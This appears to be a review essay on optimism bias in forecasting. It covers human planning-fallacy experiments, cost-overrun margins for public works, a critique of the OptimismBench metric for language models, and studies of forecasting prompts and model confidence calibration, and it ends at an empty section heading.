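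People who forecast someone else's work can be too pessimistic. In 1994 Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers information about students who had to complete a computer assignment, including the deadline and the student's own forecast. Some observers also read about the student's plans, past finishing times, or both. The students took 6.8 days on average, compared with their own average forecast of 5.5 days and the observers' 8.5. The observers' forecasts missed by an average of 2.7 days in either direction and the students' by 1.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two sets of forecasts correlated about equally well with the actual times.

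The observers had seen the students' forecasts, so they were in effect correcting them. They added three days, when the right correction was 1.3 days. Three days is more than twice the original bias, so adding it to every student's forecast would have made the squared error slightly worse.

However, outside observers aren't always more pessimistic. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) lists two earlier studies in which the people doing a task were more optimistic than observers, and three that found no such difference in bias. In the paper's main experiment, a coin toss decided which student in each pair would work and which would watch. The worker either counted 250 sheets of paper into stacks of ten or looked for spelling errors in a one-page story. Half of the pairs estimated the time beforehand and half afterwards, and 106 pairs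 provided usable data.

Among the pairs who estimated beforehand, counting the paper took a median of 7 minutes, while workers predicted 5 and observers 4. Finding the spelling errors took 4 minutes, while workers predicted 5.5 and observers 6. Both groups therefore underestimated the time for counting and overestimated it for spelling. A warning to allow more time would have improved the counting forecasts but made the spelling forecasts worse.

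The workers' predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual times, compared with −0.06 for the observers' predictions. The workers therefore had some idea whether they would be faster or slower than other people, while the observers had none. A manager who replaces the planner's forecast with a colleague's might lose that knowledge, even if the colleague's forecasts are less biased. The two experiments differ on this point, perhaps because Buehler and colleagues' observers had read the students' forecasts, while the observers in the paired experiment had only spent a few minutes with the worker.

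### Estimates that make themselves true

A person who both forecasts a task and does the work can also make the forecast accurate by asking for extra time and then using all of it. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022), in *Hidden inefficiency*, tested whether people do this when their pay depends on accurate estimates.

In each of three rounds, the 198 participants estimated how long they would take to complete five tables of 100 cells, then worked through them. They had to tick every cell that contained the letter S and leave those that contained the digit 5, and could check the elapsed time on the screen as they worked. The software accepted a table only when it was completely correct, so everyone delivered work of the same quality.

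Accuracy pay started at 20 Australian dollars and fell by 10 cents for every second between the estimate and the actual time. Speed pay was 3,000 dollars divided by the number of seconds taken, or 10 dollars for a five-minute job. Of the participants, 116 alternated between accuracy pay alone and both kinds of pay. Another 41 received a fixed fee plus speed pay, and 41 more received only a fixed fee.

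When only accuracy is paid for, padding an estimate costs nothing, because someone who expects to need 300 seconds can say 340, wait at the end if necessary and collect the full 20 dollars. With speed pay added, each extra second around the 300-second mark costs about 3 cents. Someone running ahead of the estimate should still wait, because finishing a second too early loses 10 cents of accuracy pay, but asking for far more time than the job is likely to need no longer makes sense.

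Participants responded much as this reasoning predicts. With accuracy pay alone, their estimates were 51 seconds longer than with both kinds of pay, and they took 24 seconds longer to do the work. Neither the size of their estimation errors nor the number of mistakes they made in the tables differed significantly between the two schemes. Under accuracy pay alone, they also checked the clock more often on the last table, where waiting was safest, and took 15 seconds longer on it than expected from their pace on the earlier tables. One participant who expected to need six minutes allowed eight, "as time did not matter". Another wished they had "put in a big estimate" and finished slowly.

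The slow finish on the last table, the clock-watching and what participants wrote about their strategies are better evidence of padding than the estimates, which would not prove it alone. People on the fixed fee had nothing to gain from padding, yet in the first round they estimated 523 seconds on average and took 355, probably because they gave the estimate little thought.

A padded estimate can therefore become accurate by slowing the work, and comparing it with the outcome will not reveal the padding. In the third round, people paid only for accuracy missed their estimates by 25 seconds on average and took 343 seconds to do the work. People paid for speed missed by 58 seconds but took only 286. A company that judged its planners by accuracy would prefer the slower group. Proper scoring rules don't solve this, because they reward honesty only when the forecaster can't influence the outcome.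 Evaluators need to look at how long the work took as well as how close the estimate was, or compare the time with that of people who had no estimate to meet.

Padding could also explain some apparent successes in reducing optimism. In a 1997 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, people who were paid for accurate forecasts overestimated how long they would need for word puzzles. The researchers concluded that the payment had made people less optimistic, but Lorko and colleagues point out that people would give the same long forecasts if they were deliberately allowing themselves extra time.

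### Giving planners the average of past projects

A companion experiment in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) made padding difficult by removing watches, phones and clocks. Participants had to search ten grids of 16 numbers, each containing one pair that added up to 100. The experimenters deliberately did not mention that the numbers had decimals, so the task looked much easier than it was.

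A baseline group received only these instructions. Two other groups also learned that earlier participants had taken 18 minutes and 13 seconds on average, which was the baseline group's average. One group learned this before estimating, and the other learned it after making a first estimate, which they could then revise. A fourth group did not get the average but saw a sample grid, so its members knew about the decimals. Times in the table are in seconds, and a negative average error means the estimates were too short.

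| | People | Average estimate | Average time taken | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38 | 601 | 1,093 | −492 | 725 |
| Past average, shown after a first estimate | 29 | 814 | 986 | −171 | 425 |
| Past average, shown before estimating | 29 | 798 | 914 | −115 | 275 |
| Sample grid | 34 | 1,149 | 1,144 | +5 | 1,012 |

The sample grid cut the average error from more than eight minutes to five seconds. But people in that group still missed by nearly 17 minutes on average, which was no better than the baseline and possibly worse. Their estimates ranged from a couple of minutes to almost two hours, and the overestimates happened to cancel the underestimates. Judged by average error alone, the sample grid would look better than the past average, which left some bias but roughly halved the size of the errors. All the groups rated their confidence at about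 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5, despite these differences in accuracy.

The published means and standard deviations also allow a rough comparison between the planners' estimates and the past average they were shown. If everyone who saw the average before estimating had repeated it, their root-mean-square error would have been about 440 seconds, compared with about 380 for the estimates they gave. For the group that saw it later, repeating it would have given an error of about 540 seconds, compared with 550 for their own estimates. These differences mean little with 29 people in each group, but most of the improvement in accuracy seems to have come from the average itself.

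This was close to an ideal case for the method. The past participants had done the same task, and the misleading instructions guaranteed that the first estimates would be far too low. A company's past projects, and perhaps a person's own, resemble the next one less closely. In another of their 1994 experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked students to connect their experience of past assignments with a new one before forecasting when they would finish it. The students' bias disappeared, but their errors were no smaller and their forecasts correlated no better with the actual times. They usually finished assignments about one day before the deadline, and forecasting the same again would have been far too pessimistic.

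### Percentage margins for public works

Governments use past averages on a much larger scale. The British Treasury issued guidance on optimism bias in 2003 as a supplement to its Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and his colleagues compared the predicted and actual costs of many projects and derived a percentage to add to new estimates (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012, *Planning for the planning fallacy*). The Department for Transport's guidance calls this percentage an optimism bias uplift. The method, known as reference class forecasting, is a simplified form of Kahneman and Tversky's correction.

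In an invented example, a ministry estimated that ten rail projects would cost £100 million each. They cost £95, £100, £105, £110, £120, £130, £140, £160, £190 and £250 million, an average overrun of 40%. For half of such projects to stay within budget, the ministry needs to add a margin of about 25% to each estimate. A 40% margin would make the total budget for these ten projects equal their total cost, and a 60% margin would cover eight of them.

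| Margin | Projects over budget | Total budget (£ million) | Average size of error per project (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,000 | 41 |
| 25% | 5 | 1,250 | 34 |
| 40% | 3 | 1,400 | 36 |
| 60% | 2 | 1,600 | 44 |

The 60% margin leaves the fewest projects over budget, but it gives a worse forecast of cost than no margin. The ministry can reasonably use £160 million as a ceiling that costs should stay under four times in five, but it would be a mistake to treat that figure as the expected cost and compare it with the expected benefits.

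The example also shows why a fall in overruns is weak evidence of better forecasting. Wiese and colleagues cite work by Flyvbjerg and others to support the claim that reference class forecasting reduces overruns in large construction projects. But an overrun is the final cost minus the estimate, so a higher estimate reduces it even if nobody has learned anything about the project. A test of accuracy would have to count money budgeted but not needed as well as money overspent. It would also have to measure whether the larger budget raised the final cost, since contractors who know more money is available may find ways to spend it, as the participants in the padding experiment did with time.

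A single margin cannot separate good projects from bad ones within a class. In the example, one project cost £95 million and another cost £250 million, but both were estimated at £100 million, so both are adjusted to £140 million. Margins can change the order of projects from different classes. If road projects overrun by only 10%, a road estimated at £120 million becomes cheaper than one of these railways after adjustment, at £132 million against £140 million. Narrower classes would separate more projects, but each would contain fewer past cases. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues object that the margins are already so specific that the figure for single-span bridges doesn't help with double-span ones.

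They also worry about how contractors will respond. In their example, a contractor who knows the government will add 25% underestimates by 20%, so a £100 million job is quoted at £80 million and adjusted back to £100 million. An honest contractor who quotes £100 million is adjusted to £125 million and looks more expensive. If many contractors do this, past overruns are no longer a good guide to new estimates, and the margin has to rise again.

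The size of the bias also varies between sets of projects. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues had data from two sources on about 4,000 public and private projects in the United States and the United Kingdom from 1986 to 2008. Practically every project in one set went over budget, but they found little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration in the other. A margin calculated from the overrunning projects would have made the estimates in the other set much too high. Their analysis was preliminary, but it supports checking a margin against recent projects of the same kind before applying it.

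The best argument for a fixed margin is that, for budgeting, getting the average right matters more than getting each project's figure right. A ministry paying for all ten railways needs £1,400 million, which is exactly what it has set aside with the 40% margin. It doesn't need to know in advance which projects will use the extra £400 million, especially if it holds that money centrally and releases it as costs become clear. This argument is good for a large programme of projects whose overruns are mostly unrelated. It is weaker for one very large project, which has no others to balance it, and for a programme in which rising steel prices or wages push up every project's costs together.

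The argument doesn't extend to choosing which projects to build. Suppose each railway would bring benefits worth £135 million. With the original estimates, the ministry builds all ten and loses £50 million. With the 40% margin, every project appears to cost £140 million, so the ministry builds none and avoids the loss. But six of the ten would have cost less than £135 million, and building only those would have gained £150 million. To identify those six, the ministry needs information that differs between projects in the same class. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues found that the management team's experience made a big difference to performance, and that the methods of selecting contractors also mattered. In 2012 they were developing a way to predict each project's overrun from characteristics like these. They expected it to change the ranking of projects as well as the average estimate.

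## OptimismBench and a debiasing warning tested without outcomes

Researchers who study human planners can compare forecasts with results, but OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama released in July 2026, tests for optimism in scenarios that have no results.

The benchmark has 60 short scenarios about study, business, work projects, health habits, public policy and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics still feel less familiar than others. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate request, the chance that the student does not pass. Both answers are whole numbers from 0 to 100. They should add up to 100, because the student either passes or doesn't. Cho and Koshiyama call the departure from this Skew:

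Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

OptimismBench's Skew is an average over the scenarios that leaves out answers of exactly 50, which are counted as refusals. The paper treats a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, ranging from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The two pessimistic models were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

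Fifteen control items state the probability or give enough information to calculate it, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants or a fair die that someone hopes will land above 4. Every model gave the right figures, so an inability to report probabilities doesn't explain the departures on the other scenarios. But the controls can't show which way a model leans when it has to judge a probability for itself, because the information in each question determines the answer.

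### Why Skew does not measure optimism

Without the brackets, the formula is

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Swapping the two answers doesn't change the Skew. A model that gives the student a 90% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing has a Skew of +10. A model that gives a 20% chance of passing and a 90% chance of failing also has a Skew of +10, even though it rates failing as more likely than passing.

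In the abstract's example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is −15, which counts as pessimism even though the model thinks success is much more likely than failure. Cho and Koshiyama apply the formula the same way in their appendix, where GPT-5.4 gives the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. They call this pair of answers pessimistic because its Skew is −8.

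Suppose the true chance of success is t, the model's success answer is too high by a, and its failure answer is too high by b. The answers are then t + a and 100 − t + b, and

Skew = (t + a) + (100 − t + b) − 100 = a + b.

The benchmark needs no outcomes because the true chance cancels out. But an optimist overrates success and underrates failure, so a is positive, b is negative, and they cancel too. If the true chance of success is 60%, a model that says 75% for success and 25% for failure is 15 points too optimistic but has a Skew of zero. The lean towards success is (a − b)/2, and calculating it requires t, the true chance of success.

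Skew measures how much a model's estimate depends on whether the question asks about success or failure. In a pilot run, GPT-5.4's success answers averaged 54.2, while its failure answers implied an average chance of success of only 44.5. This inconsistency is a defect and a good reason to ask both ways, but it doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

Cho and Koshiyama partly deal with the problem by splitting Skew into two components, the distances of the average success answer and the average failure answer from 50. They define classical optimism as success answers above 50 with failure answers below 50, and pessimism as the reverse. When both averages are above 50, they call it compound overclaim, and they say GPT-5.4-mini's positive Skew is of this kind, not "directional optimism". They give the components for six models. The last column below averages the success answer with 100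 minus the failure answer to give a single estimate of the chance of success.

| | Average success answer | Average failure answer | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
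| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

None of the six shows classical optimism. Haiku and Gemini Pro meet the definition of pessimism, Haiku only barely, yet both count among the 14 optimistic models because their Skew is positive. Sonnet, one of the two supposed pessimists, gives success a slightly higher combined chance than either of them. The differences in the last column are too small to mean much. The 16-model result does show that 14 models gave pairs of answers that added up to more than 100 on average, but a developer can't tell from this which models need a warning against optimism.

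Pairs of answers can add up to more than 100 even when neither outcome is good or bad. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) gave models descriptions of small invented populations and asked for the chance that an item belonged to certain categories, then separately for the chance that it didn't. Two of the four systems tested gave totals above 100% for every pair. The average total was about 151% for Kev-4B, a small model built for making decisions, and 180% for an instruction-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. On the Skew scale these would be about +51 and +80. When the order of "yes" and "no" was swapped, along with their labels, Qwen's totals differed from 100% by an average of 44 points, down from 80, so the layout of the question explains part of the excess. Chen and Li took these probabilities from the models' internal scores, not from written percentages, so excesses of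 this size may not occur in OptimismBench.

The algebra also changes the meaning of some of the benchmark's other findings. Cho and Koshiyama added an encouraging or discouraging sentence to the scenarios, for example that a founder has ten years of industry experience. Encouraging sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10, but neither of the two models tested changed the sign of its Skew. Cho and Koshiyama take this as evidence that the bias is stable. But a sensible model would produce the same result whether or not it was biased. If the founder's experience raises the estimated chance of success by 14 points, it should lower the estimated chance of failure by 14, so the two changes cancel in the Skew.

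In another pilot, GPT-5.4 rated how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative of holding back. Its Skew was −37.4, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as caution. This means the two ratings added up to about 63 on average. The model may have given both options fairly low ratings or one of them a very low rating, but the total doesn't show whether that one was acting or holding back.

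### The warning experiment

Cho and Koshiyama warned one model, GPT-5.4, against optimism. The warning applied to both questions, since it mentioned underestimating negative outcomes as well as overestimating positive ones. The model's mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they report as 3.6 points, presumably because of rounding. They compare this with the original Skew of +10.0, write that the warning absorbed "only about a third" of it, and conclude that a user can't erase the bias with a warning.

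They do not say which answers the mean covers. The appendix gives the wording of the warning but no further results. They report that the bias kept the same direction after the warning, but they give no Skew for the warned model. The fall of 3.6 points could therefore be read in several ways, and the table compares each reading with GPT-5.4's averages from the pilot run.

| If the mean covers | Same mean in the pilot run | What a fall of 3.6 does to Skew |
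|---|---|---|
| Success answers only | 54.2 | Lowers it by 3.6 if failure answers stay the same |
| Failure answers only | 55.5 | Lowers it by 3.6 if success answers stay the same |
| Both kinds, pooled | 54.9 | Lowers it by 7.2 |
| Both kinds, with failure answers converted to chances of success | 49.4 | Could leave it unchanged |

The warning removed a third of the Skew if the mean covers only success answers and the failure answers didn't move. But the warning also included an instruction to raise failure answers. If the model had lowered every success answer by 3.6 points and raised every failure answer by 3.6, Skew would still be +10.0, and the warning would appear to have had no effect. On the second reading, the model's failure answers fell, so the warning made it more optimistic. On the third, the warning removed nearly three quarters of the Skew.

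The fourth reading is closest to the published 49.5. That may be a coincidence, since the experiment could have used different scenarios or runs. If this reading is correct, GPT-5.4 gave success and failure almost equal chances before the warning and rated failure as more likely afterwards.

Whether the warning helped depends on how the scenarios would have ended. On the fourth reading, it moved the average estimate away from the base rate if 50% of the scenarios would have ended in success, but towards it if 40% would have. Finding out requires questions with known answers, which other researchers have used to test prompts meant to reduce bias.

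### How to score a perfect zero

Training a model to lower its Skew could teach it only to state smaller numbers, without making it any less optimistic. Subtracting five points from every answer, to both the success and failure questions, would bring GPT-5.4's Skew from +10 to 0. This subtraction would not change the gap between the success and failure answers or the combined chance of success.

A model that assigns 10% to success and 90% to failure in every scenario has a perfect Skew of 0, and so does one that always assigns 90% to success and 10% to failure. If the company's model estimated each plan's chance of failure as 100% minus its chance of success, all five sets of estimates for the ten invented plans scored earlier would also have a Skew of 0, from the far too optimistic originals to the selective shift that ranked every plan correctly.

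Cho and Koshiyama call Sonnet's failure answers "near-accurate" because their average, 48.9, is close to 50. They conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities without overestimating risks, and that its pessimism is a bias, not a sign of greater realism.

But 50 is the accurate average only if half of the scenarios would end in failure, and nobody knows how many would, because the scenarios have no endings. If 70% would end in success, Sonnet's failure answers would be about 19 points too high on average, a considerable overestimate of risk. If only 43% would, its success answers would be almost right on average and its failure answers about 8 points too low. In the appendix, Cho and Koshiyama describe 50 as the expected value under maximum uncertainty. That makes it a reasonable reference point for describing a model's answers, but distance from 50 doesn't measure error.

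### What consistency can and cannot prove

When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* makes this more precise. If a set of probabilities is incoherent, meaning that it breaks the laws of probability, then under any proper scoring rule some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens.

In the startup example, the answers of 70% for success and 15% for failure are 15 points short of 100%, so the repair adds 7.5 points to each. This lowers the sum of their squared errors from 0.113 to 0.101 if the startup succeeds, and from 1.213 to 1.201 if it fails. Because the error falls either way, we can tell that the repaired answers are better without knowing the outcome.

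The theorem also shows that no coherent set of answers beats another in every case. Answers of 90% for success and 10% for failure have a total error of 0.02 if the startup succeeds and 1.62 if it fails. With answers of 10% and 90%, these totals are reversed. We can tell which forecast is more accurate only from the outcome, and the difference of 1.6 is more than a hundred times the reduction in error from making the answers in the startup example coherent.

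Two answers that imply different chances of success for the same event must, on average, miss the true chance by at least half the gap between them. GPT-5.4's Skew of +10 therefore means an average error of at least 5 points, but the actual error could be far larger.

Chen and Li asked each system for the same probability in two equivalent ways. Any disagreement between the two answers implies a minimum error, which they could compare with the actual error because they knew the exact probabilities in each of their 1,000 invented populations. The minimum accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error, depending on the system. Kev was more consistent than Jev, a hosted decision service, but less accurate. Kev's two answers differed by 6 points on average and missed the true probability by 29, while Jev's differed by 19 and missed by 19.

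Consistency could still be a useful substitute for accuracy if more consistent forecasters are usually more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from two forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. From these they generated related questions for ten consistency checks. One requires that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. Another requires that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

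The size of each violation is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. The table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
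| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined results support using consistency as a rough guide to accuracy when outcomes are years away. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters, and that consistency and accuracy correlate partly because better models do better at both. The negation check resembles Skew, which makes the same comparison but keeps the sign. On the news questions, this check had the lowest correlation with accuracy of all ten checks, and the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can pass it by answering 50% to everything.

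Evaluators learn little from a check that nearly every model passes. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two consistency measures, one of which compares nested outcomes such as a bitcoin price above $200,000 and above $220,000.

Even a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters wouldn't show that making one forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, adjusting its forecasts to fit its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

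Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that prompting a model to make its forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 questions about events in mid-2026, along with related questions whose answers had to be logically consistent. When they showed the model its forecasts and told it to reconcile them, it removed every inconsistency they measured, but its Brier score on the original questions got 4% worse. Calculating the nearest consistent set of forecasts, without asking the model to revise them, improved the score by 2.8%. Both results are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that a better consistent set exists but not that a model will find it, and which applies to the total score over all the related questions.

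In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but the numbers don't show which. Setting both to 45% improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

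The reasoning behind the forecasts can help determine which one to change. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read that reasoning and revise the forecasts, penalising it for errors on questions with known outcomes and for inconsistency. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. When they kept the reasoning but dropped the penalty for inconsistency, the forecasts were inconsistent much more often, but the score improved by 9.7%, which was not significantly different from the full method.

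## Forecasting prompts and confidence cues scored on known answers

Researchers can score forecasts of real events once the outcomes are known, which they cannot do for OptimismBench's scenarios. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions about real events to test whether rewording a prompt improves language models' forecasts.

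The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real forecasting questions, and covered subjects such as elections, conflicts, economics and the weather. Each had a yes-or-no answer that became known in December 2024. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Their training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so it could not have included the answers. Each model answered every question under 38 prompts. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added an instruction or changed the request. For each question and model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from each other prompt's score, so a negative change means the forecast was more accurate than under the control prompt. The table shows nine of the 37 prompts.

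| Prompt | Added instruction | Mean forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.453 | – |
| Frequency-based reasoning | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in yes | 0.427 | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events happened | 0.428 | −0.011 |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | 0.435 | −0.011 |
| Premortem | Explain how the event came about, then how it failed to | 0.469 | −0.008 |
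| Self-critique | Check the reasoning for mistakes | 0.429 | −0.004 |
| Overconfidence warning | Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| Anti-anchoring | Ignore initial values and assumptions | 0.441 | +0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of evidence | 0.476 | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Draft five answers and pick the best | 0.470 | +0.033 |

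Lower forecasts in this study are not always less optimistic. One question asked whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, so a lower probability was more optimistic. Another asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on one date than on another, and neither answer is the optimistic one. The study therefore provides direct evidence about accuracy but only indirect evidence about optimism. It can still show whether a fall in the average forecast reliably indicates that the forecasts have become more accurate.

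Prompts with lower mean forecasts tended to score better on these questions. Across the 37 prompts, the rank correlation between the mean forecast and the change in Brier score is about 0.65. This would happen if fewer questions ended in yes than the models predicted. On a set where yes was more common, the same prompts could have made the forecasts worse. The 37 results are not independent, because every prompt was tested on the same 100 questions.

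Prompts that produced lower forecasts were not always more accurate, which matters when choosing a single prompt. Self-critique had the third-lowest mean forecast of the 37 prompts and the premortem had one of the highest, yet the premortem had the better Brier score. This premortem differed from Klein's because the model had to imagine both success and failure. It also had to imagine them "one year from now", although the questions would resolve within weeks. Anti-anchoring lowered the mean forecast by about half as much as the base-rate prompt but did not improve accuracy.

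### What the two harmful prompts changed

Bayesian reasoning and the propose-evaluate-select prompt made forecasts significantly worse. Both raised the average forecast, but the formula for a uniform shift shows that this cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. Bayesian reasoning raised the average by 2.3 points. Adding that much to every forecast would worsen the Brier score by 0.021 if every question resolved no, and by less otherwise, but the score worsened by 0.030. For the propose-evaluate-select prompt, the maximum is 0.016, and the score worsened by 0.033.

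Most of the accuracy lost under the Bayesian reasoning prompt seems to have come from forecasts that were more spread out but did not track the outcomes any better. Their standard deviation was 0.250, compared with 0.185 under the control prompt, which adds 0.028 to the variance. In Yates's decomposition of the Brier score, that extra variance counts as error unless the forecasts also track the outcomes more closely.

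Chain of thought also made forecasts bolder, with a standard deviation of 0.221, close to the 0.224 for propose-evaluate-select, but its Brier score was 0.044 better than that prompt's. Its lower average forecast explains only part of that gap. If 35% of the questions had ended in yes, for example, the difference in averages would account for 0.007. The rest would have to come from a closer match between forecasts and individual outcomes, which neither the average nor the spread measures.

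The prompt most similar to the OptimismBench warning told models to be cautious of overconfidence and to consider the uncertainties carefully. It had almost no effect and did not make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 13.7 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt. Telling models that a Brier score would measure their accuracy did not help either (+0.006).

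Another prompt offered a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing at 50%. Read literally, this rewards extreme forecasts whether or not they are right. The forecasts' average distance from 50% rose to 16.0 points, and the Brier score worsened by 0.006, which is small enough to be due to chance.

### How certain the improvements are

None of the improvements in the main analysis was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. Without that correction, about two of 37 useless prompts would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The paper's table also lists p-values as uncorrected, but they seem to be corrected already. The gain from frequency-based reasoning has a z-ratio of −2.56, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, but the table gives 0.128. Before any correction, then, four prompts passed the test for improvement: frequency-based reasoning,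 base rate first, chain of thought and "step-back", which asks for a general principle first. None passes after a single correction, so the conclusion of the main analysis still holds.

Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a simpler test that treats the nearly 400 forecasts under each prompt as independent. In that test, the frequency-based reasoning, base-rate-first and step-back prompts remained significantly better than the control after correction. But four models answering the same question are likely to be right or wrong together, so the forecasts are not independent and the main analysis deserves more weight.

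The base-rate prompts may still improve accuracy. The margin of error on each change is about ±0.011, so the true gain from frequency-based reasoning could be around 0.02 or close to zero. The four models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. A gain of 0.014 would be large compared with the models' lead of 0.023 to 0.042 over that baseline, but confirming it would take several hundred more questions.

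### Combining the prompts

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the prompt elements that had looked promising and also tested prompts from other sources. They used the same 100 questions and added o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows seven of the 18 new prompts.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate, pros and cons, premortem, scenarios and frequency | −0.009 |
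| Frequency and chain of thought | −0.008 |
| All the promising ingredients, including the premortem | −0.006 |
| Base rate and frequency | −0.004 |
| Base rate and chain of thought | 0.000 |
| Scenarios and premortem | +0.004 |
| Odds under several conditions, written by expert forecasters | +0.023 |

Only the last of these changes was significant, and it was for the worse. The premortem appears in three of the combinations, two of which scored slightly better than the control and one slightly worse. Its effect cannot be separated from that of the other elements in each combination.

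The prompt combining base rate and frequency is the clearest case of forecasts falling without much gain in accuracy. Its average forecast was 38.4%, nearly seven points below the control prompt's average in the first study, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.004. Each prompt alone had lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points and improved the score by 0.011 or more. The two studies used different sets of models, so the comparison is rough.

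The second study should have favoured the combined prompts, because the researchers had picked the components based on their results on the same questions. Any component that had benefited from luck in how those questions turned out would have benefited again. Even so, no combination did better than frequency-based reasoning had done alone.

All six models date from 2024, and stronger ones may respond differently. In the closest test on a recent model, Yuan and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts, which made them less accurate.

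### Confidence that moves while the answers stay the same

When a model rates its own answer, it estimates the probability that the answer is right, and optimism means overconfidence. Researchers can score these estimates on any question with a known answer. Several have found that a prompt can greatly change a model's stated confidence while its answers stay about equally accurate.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions ranging from high-school to doctoral level, in sets of ten. They told the models to play an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models predicted higher scores when playing experts and lower scores when playing laymen, but their actual scores were about the same in every role.

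When a model playing a layman answers as accurately as before, its lower confidence is a poor estimate of its accuracy, though it may be a sensible estimate for a real layman, who would do worse on these questions. If the model was overconfident to begin with, the role could bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy, but only because the drop happened to be about the right size for those questions.

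In the same paper, lowering a model's confidence improved calibration on some questions and worsened it on others. Instead of asking for an answer and a confidence rating together, Xu and colleagues asked the model how many of ten questions it could answer, and collected the answers separately. This reduced overconfidence on hard questions. For GPT-4o on doctoral-level chemistry, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 48.5 to 16.1 percentage points, with accuracy between 35% and 38%. But on college biology, where Llama's confidence was already almost exactly right, its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points, with 90% accuracy under either method. They acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

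On 100 short factual questions, GPT-4o went from an average confidence of 87% with 31% of its answers right to 25% with 36% right. The gap shrank from 56 points too high to 11 points too low, which is a big improvement even though it overshot. (The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for the second result, but ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.)

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, criticism, approval and even irrelevant text placed before a question all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its relation to their internal probabilities. A developer who criticises a model to lower its stated confidence may therefore raise it. Instructing the models to report their internal probabilities did not significantly strengthen the relation.

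Stated confidence may still help to rank answers even when the figures are far too high. In a small experiment in the same paper, GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times. Taking the most common answer gave 73.1% accuracy, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave 78.3%. The unweighted votes came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so part of the gain may be due to the change of prompt.

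### Where the stated figure comes from

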